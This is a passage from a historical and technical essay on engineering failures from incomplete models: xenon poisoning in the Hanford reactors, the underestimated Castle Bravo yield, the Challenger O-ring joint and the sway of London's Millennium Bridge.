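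Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè had identified xenon-135 at Berkeley before the war and measured its half-life, but Wu had held the paper back because it also dealt with fission. A letter Wu co-signed in *The xenon-135 cross section* (Physics Today, 1965) describes how the project obtained a copy after the shutdown and used it to help confirm the isotope. Nobody had known the isotope's cross-section, which turned out to be about 3.5 million barns, when the largest on record was about 50,000.

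### Why smaller reactors had not shown it

About 6 in every 100 fissions lead to a xenon-135 nucleus, nearly all of them by way of iodine. Each xenon nucleus then either decays or captures a neutron. Let b be the rate of decay and s the rate of capture, which rises with the reactor's power. Once the xenon has built up to a steady level, the number of neutrons it takes per fission is

0.06 × s / (b + s)

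At very low power, s is tiny compared with b, so almost all the xenon decays before it can capture a neutron, and the loss is close to zero. At very high power, almost every xenon nucleus captures a neutron, and the loss approaches 0.06 neutrons per fission, or about 2.5 per cent of the 2.4 released. Babcock put the reactor's entire reserve at about 2 per cent.

A model without the xenon term could agree well with measurements near zero power and still be badly wrong at 250 megawatts. More precise measurements at low power would mostly have confirmed the model. According to the Manhattan District's history, if xenon had absorbed even more strongly, the designers would probably have discovered the effect in the experimental reactors and allowed for it.

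Wheeler had worked out that fission products would cause no serious trouble unless one of them had an absorption cross-section above roughly 150,000 barns. In the one attempt to find such an absorber, he and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to see whether X-10's behaviour at startup and shutdown showed signs of one. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell. Babcock thought he had the rank to insist on a proper measurement, but he decided not to because he needed to stay on good terms with the people there. More than forty years later, he said he still did not know if he had been right.

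### Why there were 2,004 channels

The theory indicated that 1,500 fuel channels would be enough, but DuPont built the reactor with 2,004. Fuel in the extra channels makes the active core larger, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through its surface and k rises.

The people involved gave different reasons for the extra tubes, mostly decades later. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves, the DuPont engineer who usually gets the credit, warned of "mythology" about them. He said the physicists at the University of Chicago kept revising their design, and DuPont insisted on a reserve of 10 per cent above whatever they specified, as "a safety factor against misadventure". Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, another DuPont engineer, with a one-third margin that was normal practice in chemical plants. Babcock remembered that other engineers kept adding instrument holes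 and bigger safety rods, and that the aluminium tubes came out slightly thicker than planned. Each change slightly reduced k, the neutron multiplication factor.

Wheeler, whose job was to think of things that could go wrong, remembered the added channels as a response to his warnings about fission products. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, he said that Graves added them after asking him what the new nuclei might do. Documents from closer to the time support him on this point. The Manhattan District's history states that the designers recognised early that fission products might absorb a serious number of neutrons. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), an internal Hanford report, states that the designers provided excess reactivity in case this happened, without knowing which isotopes would be responsible.

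Xenon was therefore the kind of surprise people had been worrying about. DuPont's engineers also generally distrusted a calculation that physicists kept changing. One of them, Charlie Wende, expressed this distrust in a comic poem, which the Nuclear Museum quotes in its profile of Graves. In the poem, Graves roars at the designers to "give it stuff to spare" because the physicists may have missed something.

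The decision came just before the reactor's steel and masonite shielding blocks were due to leave the factory, the only place where workers could bore the extra holes. Babcock recalled that the change delayed the work by about a week and made him unpopular with the manufacturing division for several more weeks.

### What the spare channels were worth

After the diagnosis, operators added fuel in stages and measured the power the reactor could sustain. The figures come from the Manhattan District's history.

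| Channels loaded | Sustained power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 901 | about 3 |
| 1,003 | 17 |
| 1,128 | 30 |
| 1,300 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 90 |
| 2,004 | 250 |

The physicists had predicted that a full load would produce 216 megawatts and that power would then rise gradually as neutrons burned up boron and other impurities. The reactor reached 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945.

With the 1,500 channels that the theory called for, the reactor ran steadily at 90 megawatts, 36 per cent of its design power. Babcock's estimate was similar, perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250. Adding a third more channels nearly tripled the output, which mattered enormously to a wartime programme, but the reactor could run without them. These figures don't support Graves's statement that it would not have run without the reserve, or Bankoff's view that it might have been inoperable.

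Even with the reserve, the omission delayed the first reactor, which took more than four months to go from starting production to full power. The third reactor, whose operators loaded all 2,004 channels from the start, took eleven days.

The extra fuel also required extra capacity to control the reaction. After a long enough shutdown, the xenon decays, and all the fuel that was compensating for it becomes surplus. The Manhattan District's history describes the reactors in that state as much more hazardous than anyone had planned for, because their power could rise much faster. Operators could keep them in check because the control systems had also been overbuilt, with nine control rods in each reactor when the calculations had indicated about three. Before loading the last 500 channels of the first reactor, operators waited until they had loaded the second with fuel but no water, to make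 sure that its safety rods could hold the reaction if the cooling water ever drained away.

### Castle Bravo

The United States set off Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, which contained lithium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily, when it absorbs a neutron, and the designers were counting on that reaction. They treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can break up lithium-7 as well:

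lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium-4 + slower neutron

The result was a large amount of tritium that the calculation had not included. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons. *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives it as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

The Bravo designers had in effect set the rate of one lithium-7 reaction to zero. This could be called a wrong number, but it removed the reaction from the calculation, and better figures for lithium-6 would not have restored it. The same is true of xenon at Hanford, although the Hanford designers knew that their calculation lacked figures for fission products, whereas the Bravo designers believed they had an answer for lithium-7.

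### What earlier tests had covered

The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, showed that a large fusion explosion was possible, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so the test could not reveal an error about lithium. Years of making tritium in reactors did not reveal the error either. The Hanford reactors were already irradiating lithium compounds for this purpose in 1946, using the lithium-6 reaction. Most neutrons in a graphite reactor are slow, because the graphite slows them, and slow neutrons cannot break up lithium-7. Laboratory measurements with fast neutrons could have shown the lithium-7 reaction on a small scale.

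Bravo is therefore a poor example of a "validated but incomplete" model, because nobody had compared the yield calculation for this kind of fuel with a full-scale explosion. The test was the first chance to check the predicted yield, but the plans for keeping people safe already depended on that prediction.

### Fallout and the wind

Fallout from Bravo spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. It exposed American servicemen and the people of Rongelap, an atoll roughly 100 miles east of Bikini, to dangerous levels of radiation. A medical programme called Project 4.1 then studied the effects on the islanders, according to Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026). The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its crew of 23. The radio operator died that September. The public outcry contributed to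 the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The missing reaction explains only part of this. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* reports that forecasters had expected high-altitude winds to carry the fallout away, but it came down on inhabited islands. That error was in a different model from the one used to predict the yield. With the same wind, a 6-megaton explosion would probably still have dropped fallout on Rongelap, though less of it. Most of the fallout would have gone elsewhere, even at 15 megatons, if the winds had matched the forecast.

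### How much margin Bravo would have needed

DuPont's margin at Hanford was about a third. The same margin on Castle Bravo's predicted yield of 6 megatons would have prepared the test's planners for 8 megatons, but they needed to be ready for 15, a margin of 150 per cent. They would have found little sign of this in the record before March 1954, but the rest of the test series suggests that errors of this size were not isolated. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle*, a hobbyist history, notes that one device in the series fell far short of its predicted yield and two produced more than twice theirs.

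A smaller margin would have been enough for the blast alone. The distance at which a given blast pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield, so multiplying the yield by 2.5 increases that distance by only about 36 per cent. Adding a third to the safety distance, the same proportion as DuPont's margin, would very nearly have covered the increase.

Fallout is different because its path depends on the wind. No allowance for error in the yield protects people who are downwind when the planners expected them to be upwind. To avoid depending on the forecast, the planners would have had to clear a full circle around Bikini. A circle reaching as far as Rongelap covers about 31,000 square miles, more than four times the area the fallout reached, and they would have had to evacuate Rongelap before the test.

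At Hanford, a reserve of extra fuel could cover many different surprises because xenon, boron in the water and thicker aluminium tubes all absorb neutrons. The loss to xenon was also limited, since xenon could not absorb more neutrons than there were xenon nuclei. Anyone who proposes margins as protection against unknown mechanisms, including when approving an AI system's actions, needs some reason to think the unknown effect will draw on the quantity held in reserve.

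The Hanford engineers also had time to respond, because their reactor failed by shutting itself down over several hours. They could run it again at low power, work out the cause and add fuel a few hundred channels at a time. A bomb test doesn't allow this. By the time anyone could measure Bravo's yield, the only useful protection was the distance the planners had already put between the explosion and other people.

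## The Challenger O-rings and low temperature, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A night of freezing weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas had leaked past them. Unlike the designers of Castle Bravo, who had no earlier explosion of that kind to learn from, the engineers responsible for the shuttle's boosters had results from nine years of tests and 24 flights. Those results had repeatedly shown that the joint did not behave as its designers expected.

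### How gas was supposed to close the joint

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, shipped it by rail in four segments, and crews at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked them upright, connecting them at three "field joints". At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment, called the tang, slid into a U-shaped slot, called the clevis, in the top rim of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint in grooves and pressed against the tang. A layer of putty separated them from the burning fuel.

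The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the official inquiry, describes how the designers expected the joint to seal:

1. The fuel ignites, and gas pressure pushes the putty outwards.
2. The putty acts like a piston and compresses the air between it and the first O-ring, the primary.
3. The compressed air drives the ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis, which closes the gap.
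4. If gas gets past the primary ring, it drives the secondary ring into place in the same way.

Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation stopped most of the gas and a single O-ring served as a backup, but the shuttle's O-rings had to take the full pressure. The shuttle's tang was also longer, to make room for the second ring, so it bent more easily.

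### Joint rotation

Thiokol's analysis predicted that pressure inside the booster would bend the tang and clevis towards each other and squeeze the rings harder. In 1977 engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, mainly to check the strength of the steel. The steel held, but the tang and clevis bent apart, by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary ring. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, loosened the joint when it needed to tighten.

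Thiokol's engineers didn't think the test proved there was a serious problem, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it did. In October 1977 Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. In January 1978 he drafted a memo for his branch chief warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In 1979 he visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff said the gap was larger than any they had seen. Thiokol kept disputing how far the joint opened, and the two sides eventually agreed to settle it with a "referee" test, which they had not finished when Challenger flew.

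By 1980 NASA had recorded in its list of critical parts that the secondary ring was unreliable once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Many managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases. According to the Rogers Commission, the analysis behind this belief covered only the dimensions of the metal parts and ignored the effect of temperature on the rubber.

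### How fast the rubber springs back

When the joint opens, a squeezed O-ring has to expand to stay in contact with the tang. Let g(t) be the extra gap that has opened by time t after ignition, and let r(t, T) be the distance that rubber at temperature T has sprung back by then. Without help from gas pressure, the ring keeps contact only while

r(t, T) ≥ g(t)

The Commission found that the gap opening at the joint, g, grew fastest between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds after ignition and reached its full value by 0.6 seconds, up to 0.029 inch at the primary O-ring.

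In early 1985, Thiokol measured how well the O-ring rubber could stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. Its engineers squeezed the rubber between metal plates by the normal amount, then moved the plates apart roughly as far and as fast as the joint opened.

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 100°F | The ring stayed in contact |
| 75°F | The ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | The ring had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test |

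The joint opened fully in 0.6 seconds, and even at 75°F the rubber took four times as long to regain contact. So on an ordinary Florida day the ring couldn't follow the metal unaided, and the seal depended on gas pressure reaching the ring early and pushing it into the gap.

Gas can push an O-ring properly only if it can get behind the ring, and cold made that harder too. Segments grew slightly each time NASA reused them, and in the joint that failed, the gap averaged only about 0.004 inch before ignition. The narrow gap squashed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no space for gas to enter. As the joint opened, a warm ring would have sprung back and let the gas in. The Rogers Commission reported that a ring at 75°F recovers its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F.

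After the accident, engineers built small test rigs that reproduced how the gap opened and the pressure rose. With a starting gap of 0.020 inch, the ring sealed in most tests even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inch, it failed at 25°F, was marginal at 40°F and 50°F, and sealed consistently without leaking only at 55°F and above. The putty added another delay by holding back the pressure for 0.53 seconds in one test at 75°F and for 1.9 seconds in tests at 20°F, by which time a real joint would have been fully open.

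### Which temperature the requirement covered

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, took NASA's temperature requirement for them, 40 to 90°F, to mean the average temperature of the fuel. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought this was absurd. He argued that the fuel is such a good insulator that several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees, while the steel and rubber on the outside would freeze.

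The figures below come from the Rogers Commission.

| Condition | Temperature (°F) |
|---|---|
| Average temperature of Challenger's fuel | 57 |
| Joints on the coldest earlier launch, January 1985 | 53 |
| Joints in the coldest full-scale test firing, 1979 | 40 |
| Air at the time of Challenger's launch | 36 |
| Two tests of an O-ring in a metal groove | 30 |
| Coldest part of the joint that failed (estimate) | 28, give or take 5 |

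Mulloy interpreted the temperature requirement in a way that put Challenger 17 degrees above the minimum, but the joint that failed was about 12 degrees below it.

The test firings were also a poor guide to a cold launch. Thiokol fired the motors lying on their sides, and workers first smoothed out the holes that horizontal assembly had left in the putty, a step crews did not take on a shuttle. The tests at 30°F used a full-size ring and groove, with pressure rising as it does in a motor, but Mulloy told the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, that they had not used an actual joint. In 1980, a NASA review committee had asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings with fuel between 40 and 90°F. The shuttle programme replied that existing tests had verified the joint sufficiently.

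### Damage on earlier flights

The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring. Damage became common from early 1984, and Thiokol produced a mathematical model that put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inch. A laboratory ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed under pressure, so managers accepted erosion as safe.

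The physicist Richard Feynman criticised this model as mostly curve fitting in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. The model used reasonable physics to calculate the heat reaching the ring. It then assumed that erosion rose as the 0.58 power of that heat, because this roughly fitted data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so a ring could easily erode twice as much as the model predicted, which made a margin of 0.005 inch meaningless.

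In April 1985 gas eroded 0.171 inch of a primary ring in another joint, where the booster meets its nozzle. This was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the calculation applied only if the primary ring had sealed, and this one never had. A narrow jet of gas does limited damage to a sealed ring, but if the ring has not sealed, gas keeps flowing around it, which engineers called blow-by, and erodes the rubber much faster. The erosion model had no term for that flow, an omission separate from the effect of cold.

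In response, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for every flight, including Challenger's. Marshall and Thiokol attributed the erosion to a leak check done at too low a pressure, so they raised the pressure.

Blow-by had also occurred in field joints. In January 1985, after a very cold spell in Florida, a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly examined the boosters and found jet-black grease between the O-rings of two field joints, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. In October another shuttle flew with its joints at 75°F and also had blow-by in two field joints, though Boisjoly judged it much less severe.

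### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the overnight forecast for Florida was in the low twenties. That evening they held a teleconference with Marshall and with managers at Kennedy. The Rogers Commission published long passages of testimony about the call from both sides.

Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and thicken the grease around them, so the primary ring would take longer to move into place. He compared pushing a cold ring into a gap to using a brick instead of a sponge. Thiokol had already worked out that the secondary ring was a good backup for the first 0.17 seconds, a doubtful one until 0.33 seconds, and close to useless after that. If cold delayed the primary ring by even a few tenths of a second, both rings might fail. He also pointed to the blackened grease from January 1985.

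The NASA managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the cold, and he couldn't. Someone on the call mentioned the blow-by at 75°F, which suggested that temperature did not separate good joints from bad ones. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had far more blow-by.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. This limit was the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. It sensibly kept launches within observed conditions, but it was hard to defend as a threshold because the flight at 53°F had suffered some of the worst damage.

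Mulloy attacked it on those grounds. NASA had flown 24 times with no limit on joint temperature, he argued, and Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. It might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The managers had other arguments as well:

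- A ring had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint.
- If the primary ring leaked early, the secondary would still be in position to seal.
- The two tests at 30°F had worked.

Those arguments were weak for a cold joint. The cut rings were not cold when tested, so the tests showed how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, but not how long a stiff ring would take to move. The secondary ring was made of the same rubber and was at the same temperature, so it would be stiff too.

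Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. McDonald, who was at Kennedy and still arguing for a delay, said he could understand a dispute about 53°F but not a decision to fly below 40°F.

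Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready. That night, he said, Thiokol had to show that it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly described the meeting the same way. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two NASA officials at the top of the launch chain, did not hear about the objections before the launch.

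The next morning, cameras recorded puffs of dark smoke from a joint on the right booster, beginning 0.678 seconds after ignition. The puffs stopped after 2.5 seconds, possibly because ash from the fuel plugged the leak. At about 58 seconds a flame appeared at the same place.

### What the undamaged flights would have added

According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights each had two damaged joints, and the others had one. Nobody could see a trend in these seven flights. *Case study*, a set of course notes, reports that the engineers left out the flights without damage because they thought these carried no information about temperature.

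NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and all 16 flights without O-ring damage had joints at 66°F or warmer.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 250 times. (The true odds are somewhat less striking, because this calculation picks its dividing line after looking at the data.)

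The increase in leak-check pressure could also explain the damage. To make sure that putty was not hiding a bad seal, crews had begun testing the field joints with air at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 50 or 100. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and hot gas could then shoot through them onto the ring. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did eleven warmer flights, and only two of those had field-joint damage. Damage was therefore more common on cold flights even when the leak check was the same.

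### The logistic model

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a risk analysis using only data from before the accident. The University of Waterloo uses its introduction in a teaching sheet about judging a trend from part of the data. Their model gives each of the six field joints the same probability p of damage on a given flight, and relates it to the joint temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit:

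ln[p / (1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12, and ten degrees multiply them by about 3.2.

| Joint temperature | Probability of damage per joint | Expected damaged joints out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 0.08 | 0.5 |
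| 53°F | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 0.82 | 4.9 |

The last row uses 31°F, the usual figure for Challenger's joints as a whole. A standard 90 per cent interval for the probability of joint damage at that temperature runs from about 0.24 to 0.98, which corresponds to between one and six damaged joints. That range is too wide for a precise forecast, but the flights still support a strong warning.

O-ring damage also did not necessarily lead to disaster, since every earlier flight with damaged rings had returned safely. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent. By their estimate, waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

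The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* makes a similar calculation. It models only erosion, and puts its probability at 0.95 for each primary ring at 31°F, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.5 to 1. From earlier flights it estimates that about 29 per cent of eroded primary rings also let gas past, and that the secondary ring then eroded in 2 cases out of 7. Multiplying these gives about 8 per cent for each joint. An eroded secondary ring had never led to complete failure, so the data gave no estimate for that last step. Boisjoly had called it "a jump ball" in a memo in July 1985. If that means a 50 per cent chance, the risk that at least one of the six joints fails is about one in five.

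Both calculations extrapolate a long way. The earlier flights ranged from 53 to 81°F, and Challenger's joints, at 31°F, were 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. The logistic curve contains no physics of rubber, and it keeps the same shape down to 31°F only because the statisticians chose it. Michael Lavine objected in a 1991 comment that the flights alone give little information about such a low temperature, so the answer depends heavily on the choice of curve. Someone who assumes only that cold never reduces the risk of damage can draw a much weaker conclusion, that damage at 31°F was at least as likely as at 53°F.

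The test firings also fit the curve badly. Three of them had joint temperatures of 40, 45 and 49°F, and no field joint showed damage. If the curve applied to those motors, the chance of such a clean result would be well under 1 per cent. Smoothing the putty may have protected the rings, in which case the firings could not represent a launch. Or the curve may exaggerate the effect of cold. (There is also some confusion about the data. Two textbook versions disagree, according to the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, apparently because their compilers counted slightly different things.)

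None of this justifies the decision to launch. Thiokol's bench tests gave a physical reason to expect O-ring trouble in the cold, and the flight data were consistent with it. No evidence from a flight-like joint suggested that the cold was safe.

### Cold, a bad joint or a habit of accepting damage

The erosion model and the analysis of the backup ring both left out the effect of temperature on rubber, and that effect decided what happened on 28 January. This missing physics is a common explanation for the Challenger disaster, but it is incomplete, because Thiokol had measured the effect by June 1985 and sent the results to Marshall that August. Unlike the xenon at Hanford, the stiffening of cold rubber was already known to the engineers, who had explained it to the people deciding whether to launch.

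The Rogers Commission put more weight on the joint itself. It blamed a faulty design that was "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors". Temperature was one of these, along with the dimensions of the parts, reuse, the putty and the forces of launch. The evidence for this is strong. The joint opened when it should have closed, the rubber was too slow even at 75°F, and the primary ring that failed to seal in April 1985 was also at 75°F. Even at 60°F, the estimated 2 per cent risk would have given NASA an even chance of losing a shuttle within about 35 flights. A rule against launching below 53°F would very probably have saved Challenger's crew, but it would not have made the joint safe.

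The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol kept flying despite the O-ring damage because of a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found damage the design did not allow for, they analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They then came to see that damage as normal and judged the next flight against the new standard. In her account, people did this while following the rules, without deciding to gamble with lives. Feynman had already rejected the "safety factor of three" that officials claimed because erosion had gone only a third as far as a ring could withstand. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because engineers did not design the beam to crack.

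Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 very well, and investigators later found a similar pattern behind the loss of Columbia. It explains less about the evening before the launch, when engineers recognised the cold as abnormal and recommended against flying. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony suggests a less deliberate decision, in which the managers began asking for proof of danger and treated the lack of proof as permission to launch.

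All three accounts describe real causes, but the faulty joint seems the most basic, because a sound joint would have tolerated the cold and there would have been no damage for people to get used to.

Challenger was only partly a case of a "validated but incomplete" model, because nobody had properly tested a cold joint. The strength of the steel case was well established, but the model of the joint's movement had failed its first test in 1977, and the erosion model had failed in April 1985. For a launch near freezing, the managers relied on two tests of a ring in a groove and on motors with specially prepared putty. A better test was possible without a full-size rocket. Within months of the accident, investigators had small rigs that opened a gap at the right speed, and in these a tightly squeezed ring failed to seal at 25°F.

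## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

Arup, the engineering firm that designed the London Millennium Bridge, could reproduce the bridge's failure on the bridge itself, whereas Challenger's investigators had to work with small rigs. The new footbridge over the Thames opened on 10 June 2000, and up to 100,000 people crossed it that day. Whenever a large crowd walked on it, the deck swung from side to side, at times so far that people had to hold the railings. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* recounts that the operators tried limiting the numbers and then closed the bridge on 12 June. The design met the codes of the time and had passed wind-tunnel tests, but its engineers had treated pedestrians as a load and left out how people walk when the floor moves under them.

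### A load that responds to the bridge

The bridge is a very flat suspension bridge, with cables that rise only 2.3 metres over a centre span of 144 metres. The cables must therefore be extremely taut, and their tension provides nearly all of the stiffness. According to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an account in Ingenia by two of Arup's engineers, the bridge's sideways frequencies were similar to those of other footbridges.

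Someone who takes two steps a second pushes left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways push repeats once a second. On firm ground, it is about a tenth as strong as the downward push. When 2,000 people walk with random timing, most of their sideways pushes cancel, and the combined push is typically about as strong as that of 45 people in step (roughly the square root of 2,000). Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write that engineers before 2000 assumed the resulting sway would be negligible.

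On opening day the bridge's vertical movement matched the design predictions, but its sideways movement did not. The sideways movement occurred most often on the south span, at 0.77 cycles per second (Hz), and on the centre span, at 0.49 Hz. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) reports that the largest displacements were about 70 millimetres on the centre span and 50 millimetres on the south span.

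The model omitted a force that people exert only when the deck is already moving. More careful measurements of footsteps on a stationary laboratory floor would not have revealed it, just as still-air tests could not reveal the wind-driven negative damping at Tacoma.

### The crowd tests

Arup paid for laboratory tests of people walking on moving platforms, but decided that only a crowd on the real deck would reproduce the conditions properly. The first crowd test, in July 2000, used 100 people. Accelerometers recorded the deck's movement, and from this the engineers worked out how hard the walkers must have been pushing. The average sideways push per person, F, rose in proportion to the deck's sideways velocity, V:

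F = k V

Here k is a measured walking coefficient, not a spring stiffness. Arup put it at about 300 newton-seconds per metre, so when the deck moves sideways at 10 centimetres a second, each person adds a push of about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3-kilogram bag. The push is in the direction the deck is already moving, so Arup's engineers called the walkers "negative dampers".

The best-known test took place on the 81-metre north span, which had room for perhaps 700 people. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how people walked to the end of the span and back while the organisers increased the number of walkers in steps. The deck's acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then the sway grew so violently that the organisers stopped the test.

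Below the threshold, the bridge gave almost no warning. A bridge can therefore carry moderate crowds for years without showing how it will behave under a larger crowd, and the Ingenia article cautions against relying on such a record.

### The critical number of walkers

In *The London Millennium Footbridge*, Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) turned these measurements into a formula for the number of walkers at which the sway starts to grow. They derived it by comparing the energy the bridge loses with the energy the walkers supply.

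1. Let ζ be the damping ratio, the bridge's damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent it from swinging back and forth at all. Let f be the frequency of the sway and M the modal mass, the share of the bridge's mass that counts in that particular motion. The bridge's own damping is then 4πζfM.
2. A walker at mid-span cancels k of that damping. Someone nearer the ends cancels less, because the deck moves less there. For a crowd spread evenly along a span that sways in a single smooth curve, the average is k/2.
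3. With N walkers, the damping that remains is 4πζfM − Nk/2.

The remaining damping reaches zero when

N = 8π ζ f M / k

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give a general version of the formula for other shapes of sway.

For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues use a damping ratio of 0.0075, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms. With k at 300, the formula gives

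N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

This is less than half the 166 walkers in the test.

Some of the gap may come from the damping ratio, because the threshold is proportional to it and the published values differ. Newland gives the original damping as typically 1 per cent or less, and 1 per cent would give a threshold of 98. The simulations by Belykh and colleagues use a value equivalent to about 2 per cent, which would give 195. Low and Burnton, who both worked for Arup, warn that designers seldom know a bridge's own damping with much confidence.

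The test procedure probably raised the observed number as well. Just above the threshold the sway grows very slowly, and Strogatz and colleagues point out that the organisers were adding people faster than the bridge could respond. But with 100 walkers and the lower damping ratio, the formula gives a doubling time of about 40 seconds for the sway, so slow growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as the number of walkers passed the threshold. It seemed to need a trigger, such as a gust of wind, and they advise designers to assume one will occur.

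The coefficient k is also an average from tests on different spans and may have been too high for this one. The formula has done better elsewhere. White, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Characterisation of crowd lateral dynamic forcing from full-scale measurements*, note that a k of 300 correctly predicted when large vibrations would begin on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal. Measurements on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol and a footbridge at Singapore's Changi airport also agreed with the negative-damping model, though with different values of k.

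### Adding dampers

Arup considered stiffening the bridge until its sideways frequencies were above 1.3 Hz, too high for normal walking to drive. For the centre span, that meant almost tripling the frequency. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the bridge would have needed about nine times its stiffness, or more than ten times allowing for the weight of the added steel. Fully bracing the deck would have added only a few per cent to the stiffness, because the cables were already so taut.

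Adding damping was easier, since the formula makes the critical number of walkers proportional to ζ. The contractors installed 37 viscous dampers, which resist movement in proportion to its speed, and heavy weights on springs, tuned to absorb particular vibrations. Arup aimed to raise the damping of the sideways motions from 1 per cent or less to between 15 and 20 per cent. On the north span, an increase from 0.75 to 15 per cent multiplies the calculated critical number by 20, from 73 walkers to about 1,460, which is twice as many people as the span can hold.

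The lowest frequency needed the most damping, over 20 per cent for the centre span. Arup calculated this for a crowd of two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. Its tests had shown that above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers get in each other's way and push less on the deck. This limited the negative damping, and the engineers could design for that limit.

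The engineers checked the repair in stages. In December 2000, tests with a mechanical shaker showed that a few prototype dampers added the predicted amount of damping. Then 300 Arup staff walked over them, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution* (2000). On 30 January 2002, with all the dampers in place, 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at different speeds. The accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

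### Falling into step or keeping balance

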